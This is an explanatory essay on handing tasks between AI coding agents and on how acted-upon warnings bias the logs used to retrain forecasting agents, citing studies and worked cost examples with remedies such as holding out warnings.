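In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had another agent take over. The second agent always received the edited files. When it also received the first agent's complete record, it needed 57–59% fewer steps than with the files alone and solved 6 to 15 percentage points more tasks, depending on the model. With short notes instead of the record, it needed 20–46% fewer steps and solved 1 to 11 points more. Notes with fixed headings were no better overall than free-form notes. The extra information was especially useful when the first agent had already failed a test and started to respond, because the files don't show what it had tried.

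In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model handed coding tasks to a stronger one, or the reverse. The table shows the share of the quality gap between the two models that the handover recovered. A score of 0% means the result was no better than the weaker model's alone, and 100% means it was as good as the stronger model's.

| What the second model received, besides the edited files | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
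|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Nothing else | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger model did best without the weaker model's record, although the weaker model benefited from having the stronger one's. For the Claude pair, continuing from the complete record cost $1.61 per task, while starting over with the stronger model cost $0.90 and solved more tasks.

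Differences between the two studies could explain why these results seem to conflict with those of KC and Budathoki. KC and Budathoki's agents were closer in ability, and their instructions described the record as evidence to verify. Ganz and colleagues passed on the complete record without saying that another model had written it, so the stronger model may have treated the weaker one's mistakes as its own conclusions. The kind of task also matters. When Ganz and colleagues tested the GPT pair on web research, where the record contains facts already found, giving the stronger model the complete record recovered 96% of the gap. An agent that escalates to a stronger model should therefore pass on what it observed and mark its own conclusions as things to check.

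An agent's own account of its work can also conflict with the system's logs. For *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), Bishop, Stull and colleagues had 13 students play a game that involved running errands for patients, then write a report for a successor. The researchers tested a method that compared each report with the game's log, fact by fact. It passed on about as much useful information as a language model asked to summarise both, with much less misinformation. When the researchers combined missing and false information into one score, counting false information three times, reports based on the log alone did best. But that score leaves out the strategies and warnings in the students' reports, which the logs did not contain.

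None of these experiments gave a person a forecast and measured whether they acted on it in time. Bishop and colleagues scored the reports without having anyone continue the game. They cite more direct evidence that format matters from research in which medical errors fell significantly after hospitals adopted I-PASS, a standard format for shift handovers.

### How successful warnings spoil the training data

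Suppose 1,000 times a year, a purge takes much longer than usual, and 5% of the databases involved later run out of space if nobody acts. The agent warns about all of them, and engineers prevent 80% of the failures. The log then contains only ten failures in 1,000 cases, or 1%. If the company retrains the agent on this log, the agent learns that a slow purge carries a 1% risk, which is below the 1.25% threshold for a warning.

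The next table shows what happens if the company retrains the agent every year on the previous year's log.

| Year | Forecast for a slow purge | Warnings | Failures | Cost of reviews and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 0 | 50 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 5% | 1,000 | 10 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 0 | 50 | $250,000 |
| 4 | 5% | 1,000 | 10 | $100,000 |

Each forecast matches the log it came from, but half lead to the wrong decision. Training on all past years together only delays the problem. After one year without warnings and 16 with them, the average failure rate in the log would fall below 1.25%.

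*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proved that repeated retraining can cause this kind of oscillation in a more general model, where people respond more strongly to higher risk scores. If they respond strongly enough, the scores end up alternating between two values. Otherwise, the scores may settle at a value that already reflects people's response to them. Liley and colleagues compare the problem to flu vaccination, where the risk looks low after a successful campaign and somebody might conclude that vaccination is no longer necessary.

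*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave such forecasts their usual name. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper also gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a stable point, where forecasts match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. A stable forecast can still mislead. A 1% forecast of trouble may be correct only as long as engineers keep responding to warnings, so it isn't a reason to stop warning them.

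Live systems in medicine have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors give fluids in time and the pressure stays up, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that the developers of SPARRA, a Scottish risk score for emergency hospital admissions, had to consider this when they built version 4, because family doctors could already see version 3 and might have acted on it.

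The effect also distorts tests of a model that nobody has retrained. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors who acted on a model's alerts and sometimes prevented the predicted outcome. The model's measured AUROC fell as they acted more often and more effectively, although its forecasts were as good as before. An operator could easily conclude from the lower score that the model was broken and switch it off.

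Acting on a forecast can also make it look right. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts poor survival for certain patients, who are then refused a treatment that might have saved them. Using probes to stop runs early carries a similar risk. If a monitor stops a run that would have succeeded and the log records a failure, the next monitor trained on that log will learn that such runs fail.

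### Recovering the missing labels

The first remedy is to record what people did after each warning, and when. For a filling disk, this may be enough to tell whether the warning was right. Suppose a warning predicted that a 1,000-gigabyte disk would reach 95% full, and an engineer replaced it with a larger one. If the database later grows past 950 gigabytes, the warning was right, because a larger disk doesn't change how fast the data grow. If the engineer deleted old files instead, the later readings don't show what would have happened.

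Simply telling the model that somebody intervened may not help. People tend to intervene in the most dangerous cases, so the model may learn that an intervention is a sign of danger, as Ansari and colleagues point out.

Withholding some warnings at random gives more reliable labels. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safely updating a medical model requires recent cases handled without it. In the example, the company could withhold 100 of the 1,000 warnings. About five of those databases would then fail instead of one. The four extra failures would cost $20,000 and the company would save $5,000 on reviews, so the labels would cost $15,000 a year. The risk estimate would still be imprecise, since five failures in 100 cases are compatible with a true risk of about 2% to 11%. The company must base that estimate on the withheld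 cases alone, because including the other 900 would give a rate of only 1.4%.

Withholding a warning about a patient or a customer's main database would be hard to justify. The company could restrict the practice to test servers, but those may fail for different reasons than live servers. When there is time to spare, the agent could instead delay randomly chosen warnings. If it notices a problem 60 days ahead and the remedy takes 30, a two-week delay would show which problems go away by themselves, with much less risk than withholding the warning entirely.

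Simulations avoid this risk but, as with training, cover only the kinds of trouble that somebody has built into them.

The last option is to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. If 1% of warned databases failed and engineers prevent 80% of failures, the risk without warnings was 1%/0.2, or 5%. This estimate depends heavily on the prevention rate. At 60%, the risk was 2.5%, and at 90%, it was 10%. Ansari and colleagues use a more general version of this correction, which recovered the model's true accuracy in their simulations. It requires a good estimate of how well the intervention works, which nobody can fully verify from ordinary records because some unrecorded factor may affect both who gets treated and who recovers. Their method also covers only one prediction per patient, while the database agent makes a new forecast every day.

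Withholding a small sample of warnings would make the estimate much more reliable, because the company could measure their effect directly. In the example, 5% of databases fail without a warning and 1% fail with one, so warnings prevent 80% of failures. The company could then apply that figure to similar cases in which it always sends the warning, and measure again when its engineers or procedures change.
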